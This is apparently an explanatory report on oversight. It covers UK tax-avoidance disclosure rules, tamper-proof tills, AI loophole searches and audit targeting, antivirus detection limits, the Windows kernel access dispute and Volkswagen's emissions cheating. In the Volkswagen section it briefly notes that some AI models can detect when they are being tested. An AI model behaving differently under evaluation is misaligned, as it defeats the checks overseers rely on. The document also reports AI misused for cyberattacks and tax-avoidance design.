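Some hallmarks describe particular kinds of scheme, such as those that manufacture losses. Others are more general. *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*, a UK government document, explains that these test how a hypothetical promoter would behave, for instance whether it could charge a premium fee. The general hallmarks can catch a scheme that HMRC has never imagined, because they depend on signs that someone is selling a valuable tax trick, not on HMRC knowing how the trick works.

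HMRC then gives the scheme a reference number. The promoter must pass the number to clients, who must report it to HMRC, usually on their tax returns. Promoters must also regularly send HMRC lists of clients. One disclosure can therefore lead HMRC to every user, without it having to find the scheme separately in each return. The number does not mean that HMRC approves of the scheme, though a careless buyer might think it does.

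Officials study the disclosure and decide whether existing law defeats the scheme. If it does not, ministers can propose a change, often with effect from the day they announce it. In February 2012 the Treasury acted to close two schemes that the bank Barclays had disclosed to HMRC, and applied one of the changes retrospectively. It said this would protect more than £500 million in tax. Retrospective law is controversial because people should be able to know the rules before they act, but it removes the profit from using a scheme before the law changes.

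Recognising a scheme is much quicker than resolving the cases of everyone who used it. Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes between 2004–05 and 2011–12, according to the National Audit Office. By the end of that period HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, with an estimated £10.2 billion of tax at risk. Users generally kept the disputed money until their cases ended, so they benefited from slow investigations. Since 2014 HMRC has been able to demand the money from users of disclosed schemes before their cases are resolved.

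That change gave promoters a reason not to disclose, because a reference number that once brought mainly scrutiny can now bring their clients an immediate bill. HMRC acknowledges that disclosures have declined. Some of the decline must reflect less avoidance and some probably reflects promoters keeping quiet, but the number of disclosures can't show how much is due to each.

### What brought marketed avoidance down?

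HMRC publishes estimates of the tax lost to marketed avoidance schemes, which promoters sell to individuals for a fee. The table combines these estimates with HMRC's counts of the individuals it identified as users. The figures come from several publications, including HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) and *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)*, and Taxation's *Tax lost to marketed avoidance schemes continues to decline* (2022).

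| Tax year | Estimated tax lost | Individuals using schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | £1.5 billion | no figure |
| 2017–18 | no figure | 41,000 |
| 2019–20 | £0.5 billion | 28,000 |
| 2020–21 | £0.4 billion | 31,000 |
| 2022–23 | no figure | 36,000 |
| 2023–24 | £0.2 billion (new method) | no figure |

In March 2025 HMRC still put the current loss at about £0.5 billion. Three months later, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) estimated the loss at £0.2 billion for 2023–24. It used a new method and revised earlier years only back to 2015–16, so comparing £0.2 billion with the original £1.5 billion would exaggerate the fall. On the older figures, the loss fell by about two thirds, nearly all of it before 2020, and the number of users has since risen again.

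The official figures cannot show how much of this is due to DOTAS. They begin a year after the regime did, so there is no earlier baseline, and no comparable group of taxpayers was exempt from the disclosure rules. Parliament also added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013 and advance payments in 2014, while HMRC won a series of court cases and avoidance became embarrassing for well-known people and firms. According to HMRC, large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly left the market. DOTAS probably contributed, since a firm that values its reputation will hesitate to sell a product it has to explain to the tax authority within five days. It also identified the users whom HMRC could later ask for advance payment.

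Estimates of the whole UK tax gap are no more helpful. HMRC's 2026 edition puts the gap at 6.4% of tax due in 2024–25, down from 7.5% in 2005–06. ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) notes that HMRC revised its estimate for 2023–24 from 5.3% to 6% within a year. That revision is more than half the size of the 19-year fall.

### Promoters who do not disclose

The remaining promoters mostly sell disguised remuneration, in which a worker receives part of their pay as a "loan" or some other supposedly untaxed payment. Taxation reported that these schemes made up 99% of the avoidance schemes individuals used in 2020–21. They are often crude, and HMRC says the courts have agreed that they do not work. HMRC also thinks an existing hallmark covers them, but promoters redesign the schemes to get around it or make flimsy arguments that it does not apply. Some promoters operate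 offshore behind layers of companies.

In 2016 the government announced the loan charge, a tax on outstanding loans from such schemes, and said it would shut them down. TaxWatch's *Use of disguised remuneration avoidance schemes more than doubled after Loan Charge* says the policy failed to do so. The campaign group noted that HMRC still attributed most of the schemes to 20 to 30 organisations, as it had a year earlier. HMRC gave the same range in March 2025.

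A rough calculation suggests why penalties for non-disclosure did not deter these promoters. If £0.5 billion of lost tax is spread across 25 promoters, each accounts for about £20 million a year. If a promoter keeps a tenth of that in fees, it earns £2 million. The initial penalty for failing to disclose is up to £600 a day, or about £219,000 over a year, and a tribunal can raise it to at most £1 million. Even if HMRC caught every promoter, the fine would be smaller than a year's fees. The one-tenth share is an assumption, but the maximum fine would match a year's fees only if the true share were as low as a twentieth.

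HMRC has since relied less on promoters' cooperation. A 2021 law lets it give a suspected promoter 30 days to show that a scheme is not notifiable, and issue a reference number if the promoter fails to do so. It had forced 48 schemes into DOTAS this way by the end of 2024. It had also publicly named 135 schemes and issued 21 penalties, totalling more than £41 million, to promoters who ignored orders to stop selling a scheme, although it may never collect a penalty from a company with no assets. HMRC also uses real-time data to spot people who may have joined a scheme, and writes to them within two months. When promoters break the disclosure rules, this data provides much of the information that HMRC was supposed to get from disclosure.

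In July 2025 HMRC set out further powers in a policy paper, and the government included them in a draft Finance Bill:

- Failing to disclose a scheme would become a crime without any need to prove intent. The earlier consultation had suggested a maximum of two years in prison.
- A "universal stop notice" would ban everyone from promoting a described scheme, so that a promoter could not simply move it to a new company.
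- A "promoter action notice" would require banks, social media firms and other businesses to stop providing services connected with the promotion.
- New information notices would help HMRC find out who controls a promoter and, with a tribunal's approval, see its bank data.

The government also planned to make recruitment agencies, or the businesses using their workers, responsible from April 2026 for payroll tax on agency workers employed by an "umbrella company", which had become a common way to run these schemes. This change may matter more than the new crime because an agency with a reputation and assets has much more to lose than a shell company. HMRC also wouldn't have to find the promoter first.

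### Tills that delete sales

Some shops and restaurants hide sales with software. The till records a sale normally while the customer is there, and a hidden program later deletes some of the cash sales and adjusts the other records to match. An auditor who arrives a year later finds consistent books. In the deterrence model, r is the share of violations that a check finds. Here r can be close to zero even for a good auditor, because the evidence no longer exists.

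A sealed recording device secures the record of each sale as it is made, because the till has to send the sale to the device before it can issue a valid receipt. The device stores a copy that the owner cannot alter, numbers the sale and computes a code from its details, and the till prints the code on the receipt. If the owner deletes the sale from the till, the copy remains. An inspector can buy a meal, keep the receipt and check it against the device's memory without knowing anything about the latest deletion software.

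Quebec required restaurants to install such devices by November 2011. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) that the province had recovered C$1.2 billion in tax as a result. Over about five years, that is C$240 million a year, a little over half the C$417 million that Quebec's tax authority estimated it had lost in the restaurant trade in 2007–08. The OECD also reported that Sweden's devices raised about €300 million a year, and that VAT revenue in the affected sectors rose by 15% in the first year after Hungary introduced tills connected to its tax authority.

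These effects are large, but the estimates come from governments that had chosen and defended the systems, and simple comparisons over time also include the effects of economic growth and other enforcement. Quebec's tax authority began finding sales-deleting programs in the late 1990s, but it took more than a decade to introduce the devices as a general remedy.

A device cannot record a sale that nobody enters in the till. Governments can deal with this by giving customers a reason to ask for a receipt. The Brazilian state of São Paulo offered shoppers tax rebates and lottery prizes if they gave their taxpayer number at the till, and let them check online whether the shop had reported the sale. Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, estimated that the programme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. The firms also claimed higher expenses, as in Ecuador,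 but the state still gained more in tax than it paid out in rewards.

### Machines that look for loopholes

Tax authorities usually learn of a loophole after someone has used it. Researchers have tried to find loopholes earlier by having a computer search for them. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) modelled the contest between evaders and auditors in *Detecting tax evasion*. Their test case was a known US scheme in which a taxpayer passes an asset through a chain of partnerships so that its cost rises on paper and the taxable gain disappears.

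The program keeps a population of transaction sequences and a population of audit score sheets, which assign points to features an auditor can observe. A sequence does well if it leaves little tax to pay and attracts few audit points. A score sheet does well if it gives high scores to the sequences that avoid the most tax. In each round, the program copies the most successful members of both populations, with random changes, and discards the weakest.

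In the simulation, each time the score sheets came to flag one version of the scheme, versions without the flagged feature spread, and the score sheets changed in turn. Tax officials describe a similar pattern, but the simulation covered only one scheme and a small part of the tax code, translated by hand. It shows that this kind of search can work in a small setting. It also gives authorities a reason to keep old audit rules after a scheme disappears, since evaders may return to it.

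In *Shelter Check*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) proposed software that would read tax law in ordinary language and look for ways to exploit it. Congress could run a bill through it before voting, and the Treasury could do the same with draft regulations. They also warned that law and accounting firms could build such a tool for their clients.

The same researchers tested part of the idea in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) by asking language models to check known tax-minimisation strategies, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies. One model produced a strategy that the researchers considered entirely new. This result shows that the search is no longer confined to simplified versions of the law, but it doesn't show how often the models would succeed or how many bad ideas an expert would have to read along the way.

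Another test from 2025, *TaxCalcBench*, had models calculate US federal income tax returns, a more routine task. The best model got fewer than a third of a simplified set completely right. The two results are compatible because a single error makes a return wrong, while someone looking for a loophole can discard many failed attempts and needs only one that works. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both tests, so the results are a lower bound on what AI can now do with tax law.

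If both sides have the tool, an adviser needs only one loophole that the government has missed or not yet closed, while the government has to deal with all of them. But the government can search a draft law before anyone can exploit it, and each correction stops everyone who uses that loophole. Which side gains probably depends on how quickly the legislature acts. The UK passes a finance act most years and can make changes take effect the day they are announced, so HMRC could use a list of newly found loopholes fairly quickly. In the US, the same list might wait years for Congress to act, while private advisers could use theirs immediately. A general anti-abuse rule makes the government less dependent on finding each loophole, but it also makes the law less certain for everyone.

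Cheap AI advice could also weaken DOTAS, which works best when one promoter sells one scheme to many people. If software designs a slightly different scheme for each client, there may be no promoter in the usual sense, and the duty to disclose would fall on users, who have the least reason to comply.

### Choosing whom to audit

Tax authorities already use AI to choose which returns to audit. They usually train a model on past audits to predict which returns will yield more tax. In September 2023 the IRS announced audits of 75 of the largest US partnerships, which it had selected with the help of AI. These partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion, and their structures were so complicated that human examiners had struggled to know where to start.

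Evidence from Italy suggests that choosing audits better can uncover more evasion and bring in more tax without more auditors. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used records of sole traders to compare audits chosen by Italian tax officials with audits selected by an algorithm. They estimated that replacing the least productive 10% of the officials' audits with the algorithm's selections would increase detected evasion by as much as 38%. The money collected would rise by only 29%, since some evaders cannot or do not pay. These estimates use past data, so they do not account for how taxpayers might adjust once they learn what the algorithm flags.

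France's tax authority has used image recognition to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, checking the results against property records. By August 2022 it had found more than 20,000 in nine of the country's roughly 100 departments, worth about €10 million in extra tax. The task suits automation unusually well because pools are visible from the air and hard to disguise.

The choice of what to predict can matter as much as the quality of the model. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the agency does not know taxpayers' race. The difference arose mainly among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations, models designed to find the most unpaid tax did not select Black claimants for audit more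 often. Models designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to focus on wrongly claimed credits, tended to increase the disparity.

The Dutch tax authority had a much worse experience with a self-learning model that chose which applications for childcare benefit to check. The model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay the full benefit, which ruined many families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, since the rules were harsh and officials ignored complaints for years, but it helped them single out people who could not easily defend themselves.

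The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned that the IRS does not know how well some of its models work and may therefore be burdening honest taxpayers and missing dishonest ones. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, a range so wide that even a large improvement in detection could go unnoticed.

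Random audits can narrow that uncertainty. Because they include returns that looked ordinary, they can reveal problems that a model trained only on suspicious returns would miss. But they are tempting to cut because they bring in less money than targeted audits. HMRC has reduced its sample sizes, so its 2026 tax-gap statistics average several years of results for some small-business taxes.

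## Can antivirus software keep up with malware it can never fully detect?

Antivirus software can't always tell whether a program is malicious, even though it can usually examine the whole program. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, showed in the 1980s that this problem has no complete solution.

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no detector can be right about every program. The argument assumes a perfect detector and derives a contradiction:

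1. Suppose a detector can examine any program and always answers correctly, either "virus" or "harmless".
2. A programmer can then write a new program that runs this detector on the new program itself.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the new program stops without infecting anything. It is therefore harmless, and the answer was wrong.
4. If the detector answers "harmless", the new program infects another file, and the answer was wrong again.

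So every detector is wrong about at least one program, however skilled its makers are. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) notes that similar arguments apply to any interesting behaviour of a program, malicious or not. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) goes further and describes a virus that no program can detect without error, even after analysts have obtained a copy and fully understood it.

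The proof has only small practical consequences. It rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a detector could still be right about nearly all the programs people run. Chess and White point out that no user would mind if a scanner flagged Cohen's contradictory program. They add that every widely used scanner would raise false alarms on a huge number of files that will never exist on anyone's computer. They thought the main use of Cohen's result was to let researchers dismiss any claim to detect all viruses. Cohen also suggested tolerating some false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses.

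Antivirus software can avoid part of the problem by watching what a program does instead of predicting it. A monitor can block a program when it tries to alter another one. Cohen (1987) held in *Computer Viruses* that precise detection is impossible even while a program runs, and that the only provably safe policy was to isolate computers from one another. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that intervenes could not be perfect, if someone could define malicious behaviour precisely enough. That condition is hard to meet because the same behaviour can be malicious or wanted. Software that replaces the adverts on web pages, to take Evans's example, may be malware or an ad blocker that the owner chose to install.

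### Why false alarms matter so much

Few of the files on a computer are malicious, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 11 is real. The table shows the results at other false-alarm rates.

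| Harmless files wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts, while raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert. Antivirus makers therefore let some malware through to avoid blocking legitimate software, which can do serious damage. In April 2010 an update from McAfee, a large antivirus maker, mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus and disabled computers at many organisations.

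False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. Microsoft's antivirus product, Defender, scans more than a billion devices a month, according to the company's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025). One false alarm per thousand devices each month would add up to more than a million a month.

The usual remedy is to check in stages. The first scan in the example flags 1,099 files, of which 99 are malicious. Suppose a slower second check also catches 99% of malicious files but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first scan's. It would leave 98 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Run alone on the original million files, it would have raised about 10,000 false alarms. A test that raises too many false alarms when run on every file can therefore still be very useful on files that already look suspicious, and this matters for judging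 the AI tools described below.

### From known files to pooled data

Early antivirus software relied on signatures. An analyst studied a captured virus and picked out a distinctive string of bytes, and the software searched every file for it. Signature checks are quick and raise few false alarms, but they detect only malware that someone has already caught, or close variants of it. In the deterrence model's terms, r (the share of violations that a check finds) is near 100% for known malware and may be close to zero for anything new.

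Antivirus makers then added rules about suspicious traits, such as instructions that ordinary programs rarely contain. The software adds up these traits and raises an alert when the total passes a threshold. This can catch malware that no analyst has seen, but it also causes more false alarms because some legitimate programs have these traits too.

A third method watches what programs do on the machine. If an unfamiliar program starts encrypting thousands of documents, the software can stop it without knowing anything else about it. Cohen proposed something similar in 1984, reasoning that an observer can learn a lot from an event that is rare in normal use. But some damage may occur before the pattern becomes clear, and the software needs a detailed view of the operating system.

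Most recently, antivirus vendors began pooling data from millions of machines. When the software finds an unfamiliar file, it sends the vendor a short code that identifies the file. The vendor's records may show that ten million customers have had the same file for a year, in which case it is probably safe, or that it first appeared an hour ago on three computers. No single machine could make that comparison. Once the vendor decides that a file is malicious, it can block the file for all its customers within minutes.

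Pooling also lets vendors deal with volume. For years AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, has registered over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, far more than people could analyse by hand. But pooling also shows the vendor a good deal about what its customers run. Critics raised the same objection to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which collects investors' trades, but antivirus customers choose their vendor and can leave.

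### How long does detection take to catch up?

Older studies found that antivirus products were slow to detect new malware. In 2010 Cyveillance, a US security firm, found that popular products detected on average about 19% of newly found malware on the first day and 62% after 30 days. Lastline, another security firm, reported in 2014 that 51% of scanners recognised a new sample on the first day and 61% after two weeks.

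These figures are old, and they probably understated protection even at the time. Both firms sold services that competed with or supplemented antivirus software. Studies of this kind also tend to scan files without running them, so they don't test behavioural monitoring, and they often don't use the vendor's pooled data.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș found a much longer lag for attacks on software flaws that were not yet public. They searched records that the antivirus maker Symantec had collected from 11 million computers, looking for files that had exploited a flaw before it was disclosed. They identified 18 such flaws, 11 of which had not previously been listed as exploited before disclosure. Attackers had used the 18 flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so, as with Navinder Sarao's spoofing, the evidence was in the data long before anyone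 knew what to look for.

Independent laboratories now test complete products, connected to the internet, against live attacks. In 2025 tests by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, most well-known products blocked at least 98% of several hundred attacks. This is good evidence that modern products stop most of the malware an ordinary user is likely to encounter.

Antivirus test results are weak evidence for ranking the best products. In a test with 400 attacks, the difference between blocking 99% and 99.5% is two attacks. Even a product that blocks all 400 could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. Vendors also pay to take part in many of these tests, which gives the laboratories a reason to please them.

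The larger limitation is that a laboratory can test only with malware that someone has found. The sample will never include an unnoticed attack that a skilled group built for a single target. A score of 99% therefore covers only discovered malware, and the detection rate for all malware is unknown. Economists studying undetected insider trading had the same problem, but they could use prosecution patterns to estimate what was missing.

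### Blocking without deterring

Antivirus software does little to deter attackers. An attacker whose program fails on one computer loses almost nothing and can try another. If the attacker gains 100 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, the deterrence threshold g/(g + F) is 100/101, or about 99%. Police sometimes arrest malware authors, but many work from countries that will not extradite them.

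Antivirus software can still protect people because it runs on the machine and can stop a program at once. It needs no court order to block a file, because the machine's owner has agreed to this in advance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by contrast, studies trades days later and then has to build a case. But defenders against malware get none of the help that disclosure rules give a tax authority, because attackers have no licence to lose and keep no records that anyone can demand.

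The defenders are also much richer than most regulators. CrowdStrike, a US security company, had revenue of nearly $4 billion in the year to January 2025, almost twice what the SEC spends in a year. Customers pay because attacks are expensive, and a vendor known for missing them will lose business. Antivirus makers can therefore hire skilled people at market salaries without asking a legislature for money. Their experience shows which difficulties remain when money is plentiful, but gives little evidence of how an overseer would manage without such funds.

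Antivirus vendors also rely on each other's discoveries. Their researchers have exchanged samples since the early 1990s, even between competing companies. VirusTotal, a service that Google bought in 2012, runs uploaded files through dozens of scanners and passes samples to the companies behind them. Some firms used the results without contributing a scanner, so VirusTotal began requiring one in 2016. Sharing makes the attacker's job a little harder, because a program that one company catches soon becomes useless against the customers of many others.

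Sharing can also spread mistakes. In 2010 the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky created 20 harmless files and falsely labelled 10 of them malicious on VirusTotal. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the mislabelled files. Agreement among overseers is weak evidence if they have copied one another.

Automatic updates protect users from newly discovered malware without their having to do anything. Vendors still look for ways to deliver these updates faster. In 2026 Microsoft began releasing updates to Defender's detection and response tool for businesses separately from the monthly Windows updates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026).

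Operating systems can reduce the need for detection by restricting what may run. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), Windows has modes that allow only approved software and drivers, which make it behave more like a phone. The owner then only has to keep a list of good programs, rather than recognise every bad one. This works well for a cash machine but badly for a software developer, who creates new programs every day. It also gives a lot of power to whoever keeps the list.

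### Who decides how much antivirus software can see?

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and every running program. Microsoft gives three reasons why antivirus makers want some of their code to run there, in components called drivers. A driver in the kernel can observe the entire system, it can start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do, and it is harder for malware to disable. But a failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running.

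Microsoft decides what outside companies can do in the Windows kernel, and it also sells security software that competes with theirs. The two roles came into conflict in 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. The 64-bit version included PatchGuard, a feature that stops any program from altering the kernel, as some antivirus products had been doing. Symantec's spokesman said PatchGuard was "a good idea, but it shuts us out", according to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). McAfee made the same complaint in a full-page Financial Times advertisement, as Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported.

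Ben Fathi, who led Microsoft's security technology unit, replied that if Microsoft provided a way to turn PatchGuard off, virus writers would be the first to use it. He added that once code is in the kernel, Microsoft cannot tell whether it is malicious. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this argument, but Sophos, a British rival of Symantec, also played down the complaint, saying it did not feel locked out of anything.

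The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took up the vendors' concerns that September. Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006) records the compromise its general counsel announced on 13 October. PatchGuard would stay, and Microsoft would create new interfaces through which security products could get what they needed from the kernel. Symantec and McAfee had disputed that such interfaces would solve their problems, according to CRN's *Microsoft Releases Vista Kernel APIs To Rival Security Firms*. Microsoft published a first draft of the interfaces in December (Cherry, *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*, 2007). The vendors gained more access, but Microsoft set the terms. Fathi told Computerwoche that Microsoft defined access to the kernel as access through interfaces that it documents and supports.

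Microsoft (2009) gave the European Commission a formal undertaking that other companies' products could work with Windows "on an equal footing" with its own. The Register (2009) considered this by far the most important part of a settlement better known for giving Windows users a choice of web browsers. Suspicion of Microsoft continued, and in 2017 Kaspersky filed antitrust complaints alleging that the company favoured its own antivirus software, Defender (Redmond Channel Partner, 2017).

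The danger of deep access became obvious on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that made its kernel driver try to read memory it should not have. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, disrupting flights and hospital appointments. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World’s Biggest IT Outage* reported that experts called it the largest IT outage ever. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the fast delivery that normally protects customers had already sent it to millions of machines.

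A Microsoft spokesman said the 2009 agreement prevented the company from locking down Windows, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft blames EU rules for its inability to lock down Windows*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* contrasted Microsoft with Apple, which had made no such promise and had already closed the Mac kernel to outside developers. The Internet Governance Project (2024) described rules that force platforms to open up as a trade-off between security and ease of market entry.

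Microsoft's explanation is only partly convincing. The undertaking required equal treatment, which Microsoft could also have provided by moving every security product, including its own Defender, out of the kernel. That would have taken a lot of engineering, and Microsoft began the work only after the crash. It met security companies in September 2024 and started to design a replacement with them. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told CRN that dozens of vendors had sent specifications, some of them hundreds of pages long.

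The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Windows collects information about files, running programs and system settings and passes it to the security product, which can have Windows block an action. The product runs outside the kernel, so a crash in it should no longer bring down the computer.

Eight companies, including Microsoft, have announced products that will use the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in early 2027. Defender will have only a preview version at that point. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike, whose driver caused the crash, says the platform will "augment" its protection in the kernel. Vendors are probably reluctant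 to exchange a view of the system that they control for one that Microsoft supplies. Microsoft's list of areas for the first release omits network traffic, which many vendors collect through kernel drivers.

Microsoft has also changed the rules for updates. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members of its antivirus programme must release updates gradually, watch for problems and test how they would respond to an incident. Gradual release would probably have limited the CrowdStrike crash to a small share of those 8.5 million computers. It also makes some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, so vendors have to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of a late one.

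Throughout the dispute, Microsoft decided how far antivirus makers could see into its system, much as AI developers now largely decide how far outside testers can see into their models. Antivirus makers had money and skill, but they needed a competition authority to improve their position. The Commission could make Microsoft negotiate without understanding malware as well as Symantec did.

### AI on both sides

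Antivirus makers have used machine learning for years to score files. Language models can also do a harder task, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its finished code. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype that does this without human help. It identifies the parts of a file that seem important and examines them with standard analysis tools. It then records its evidence and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

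Microsoft reported two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, or detection rate, is the share of malicious files that the system flags.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sets of Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools could not classify | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The precision figures depend heavily on the share of files that are malicious. The numbers imply that slightly more than half the files in each test were malicious, compared with only 100 in a million in the earlier example. At the first test's error rates, Project Ire would flag 83 of those 100 malicious files along with about 20,000 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 98% to 0.4%. It therefore makes sense as a late check on files that other tools have already found suspicious.

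The second test is a fair trial of that use, and the result is better than its 26% recall makes it seem, because all these files would otherwise have gone to human experts. By the same rough arithmetic, the system found nearly 600 malicious files, missed about 1,600 and wrongly flagged about 70. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* quotes a Microsoft research manager as saying that the system had sometimes contradicted a human expert and been right. Microsoft planned to use the system within Defender. AI models have improved greatly since August 2025, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what such a system can do now.

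Attackers use AI too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that got commands from an online language model as it ran. Google later linked it to Russian military intelligence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. In January 2026 the security firm Check Point described VoidLink, a sophisticated set of tools for attacking cloud servers, and concluded that one person had built most of it with AI in a short time.

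These are individual cases that companies chose to publish, so they do not show what share of attacks involves AI. Analysts can rarely tell from finished code whether a person or a model wrote it. Attackers were using automation to produce new malware in large numbers long before language models existed, but the skill required seems to have fallen. If one person can now do what used to take an experienced team, defenders will face more of the unusual, well-made attacks that pooled data is least useful against.

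AI may help defenders more in finding software flaws than in judging whether files are malicious. As Microsoft notes, no automatic test can confirm that a program is malicious, so an expert has to review the verdict. A claimed flaw is often easier to check, because the AI can produce an input that triggers it. Defenders can then fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Similarly, a government could use AI to search a draft tax law for loopholes before passing it.

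Some AI developers have therefore given defenders early or wider access to their strongest models. In February 2026 OpenAI began a programme that gives verified security professionals fuller use of its models' cyber abilities. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it first to organisations that maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and CrowdStrike. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

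Defenders usually trail attackers, but early access gives them a lead until attackers get a comparable model. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month head start makes the defenders' tools 2.8 times as capable as the attackers'. How much that helps depends on how quickly defenders use it. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it, which takes many organisations months. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so the users who are slowest to install it may be in more danger than before it was published.

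## What can an overseer do when it cannot match the skill of the overseen?

Antivirus makers can afford to hire people as skilled as the attackers they face. Few public bodies can afford people as skilled as those at the firms they oversee, so they need checks that work even when they understand the technology poorly. Regulators of cars, banks, sport and share trading have all adopted such checks, usually after a serious failure. They measure results instead of inspecting the machine, set limits that don't depend on the firm's own calculations, keep evidence to retest when a better test exists, or stop activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold.

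### Measuring emissions on the road

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the US, it must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emission limits. In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx). They concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

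The software compared the car's movements with the published pattern. If they matched, it ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise, it cut them back so far that NOx could reach 40 times the limit. In 2014 the engineers had the software also check the steering wheel's angle, which hardly changes when a car is tested on rollers. Some AI models can likewise detect when someone is testing them.

The people who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating never examined the cars' software. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked for proposals to test European diesels on American roads, expecting them to do well. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts that road tests in Europe had found high emissions, and that the ICCT hoped to show European legislators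 that carmakers could do better. Carder and Besch's team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Volkswagen had sold some 590,000 cars with the cheating software, so the study cost about 12 cents per car.

The team fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that analysed their exhaust on the road. The tests covered five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road, and one car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. A laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also ran the official test on two of the cars. The table gives the results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

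| Car | NOx on the road, relative to the limit | NOx in the official test, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | about 50% |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | about 36% |
| BMW | at or below the limit, but about 10 times on the hilly route | no result |

The BMW showed that a diesel could stay within the limit on ordinary American roads, which made the Volkswagens' results harder to excuse. But the study did not prove that anyone had cheated. The US had no on-road limit for cars. Dan Carder, who helped lead the study, said that road results three or four times the laboratory level would not have been surprising (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). The BMW itself did badly on hills, and Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few to generalize from.

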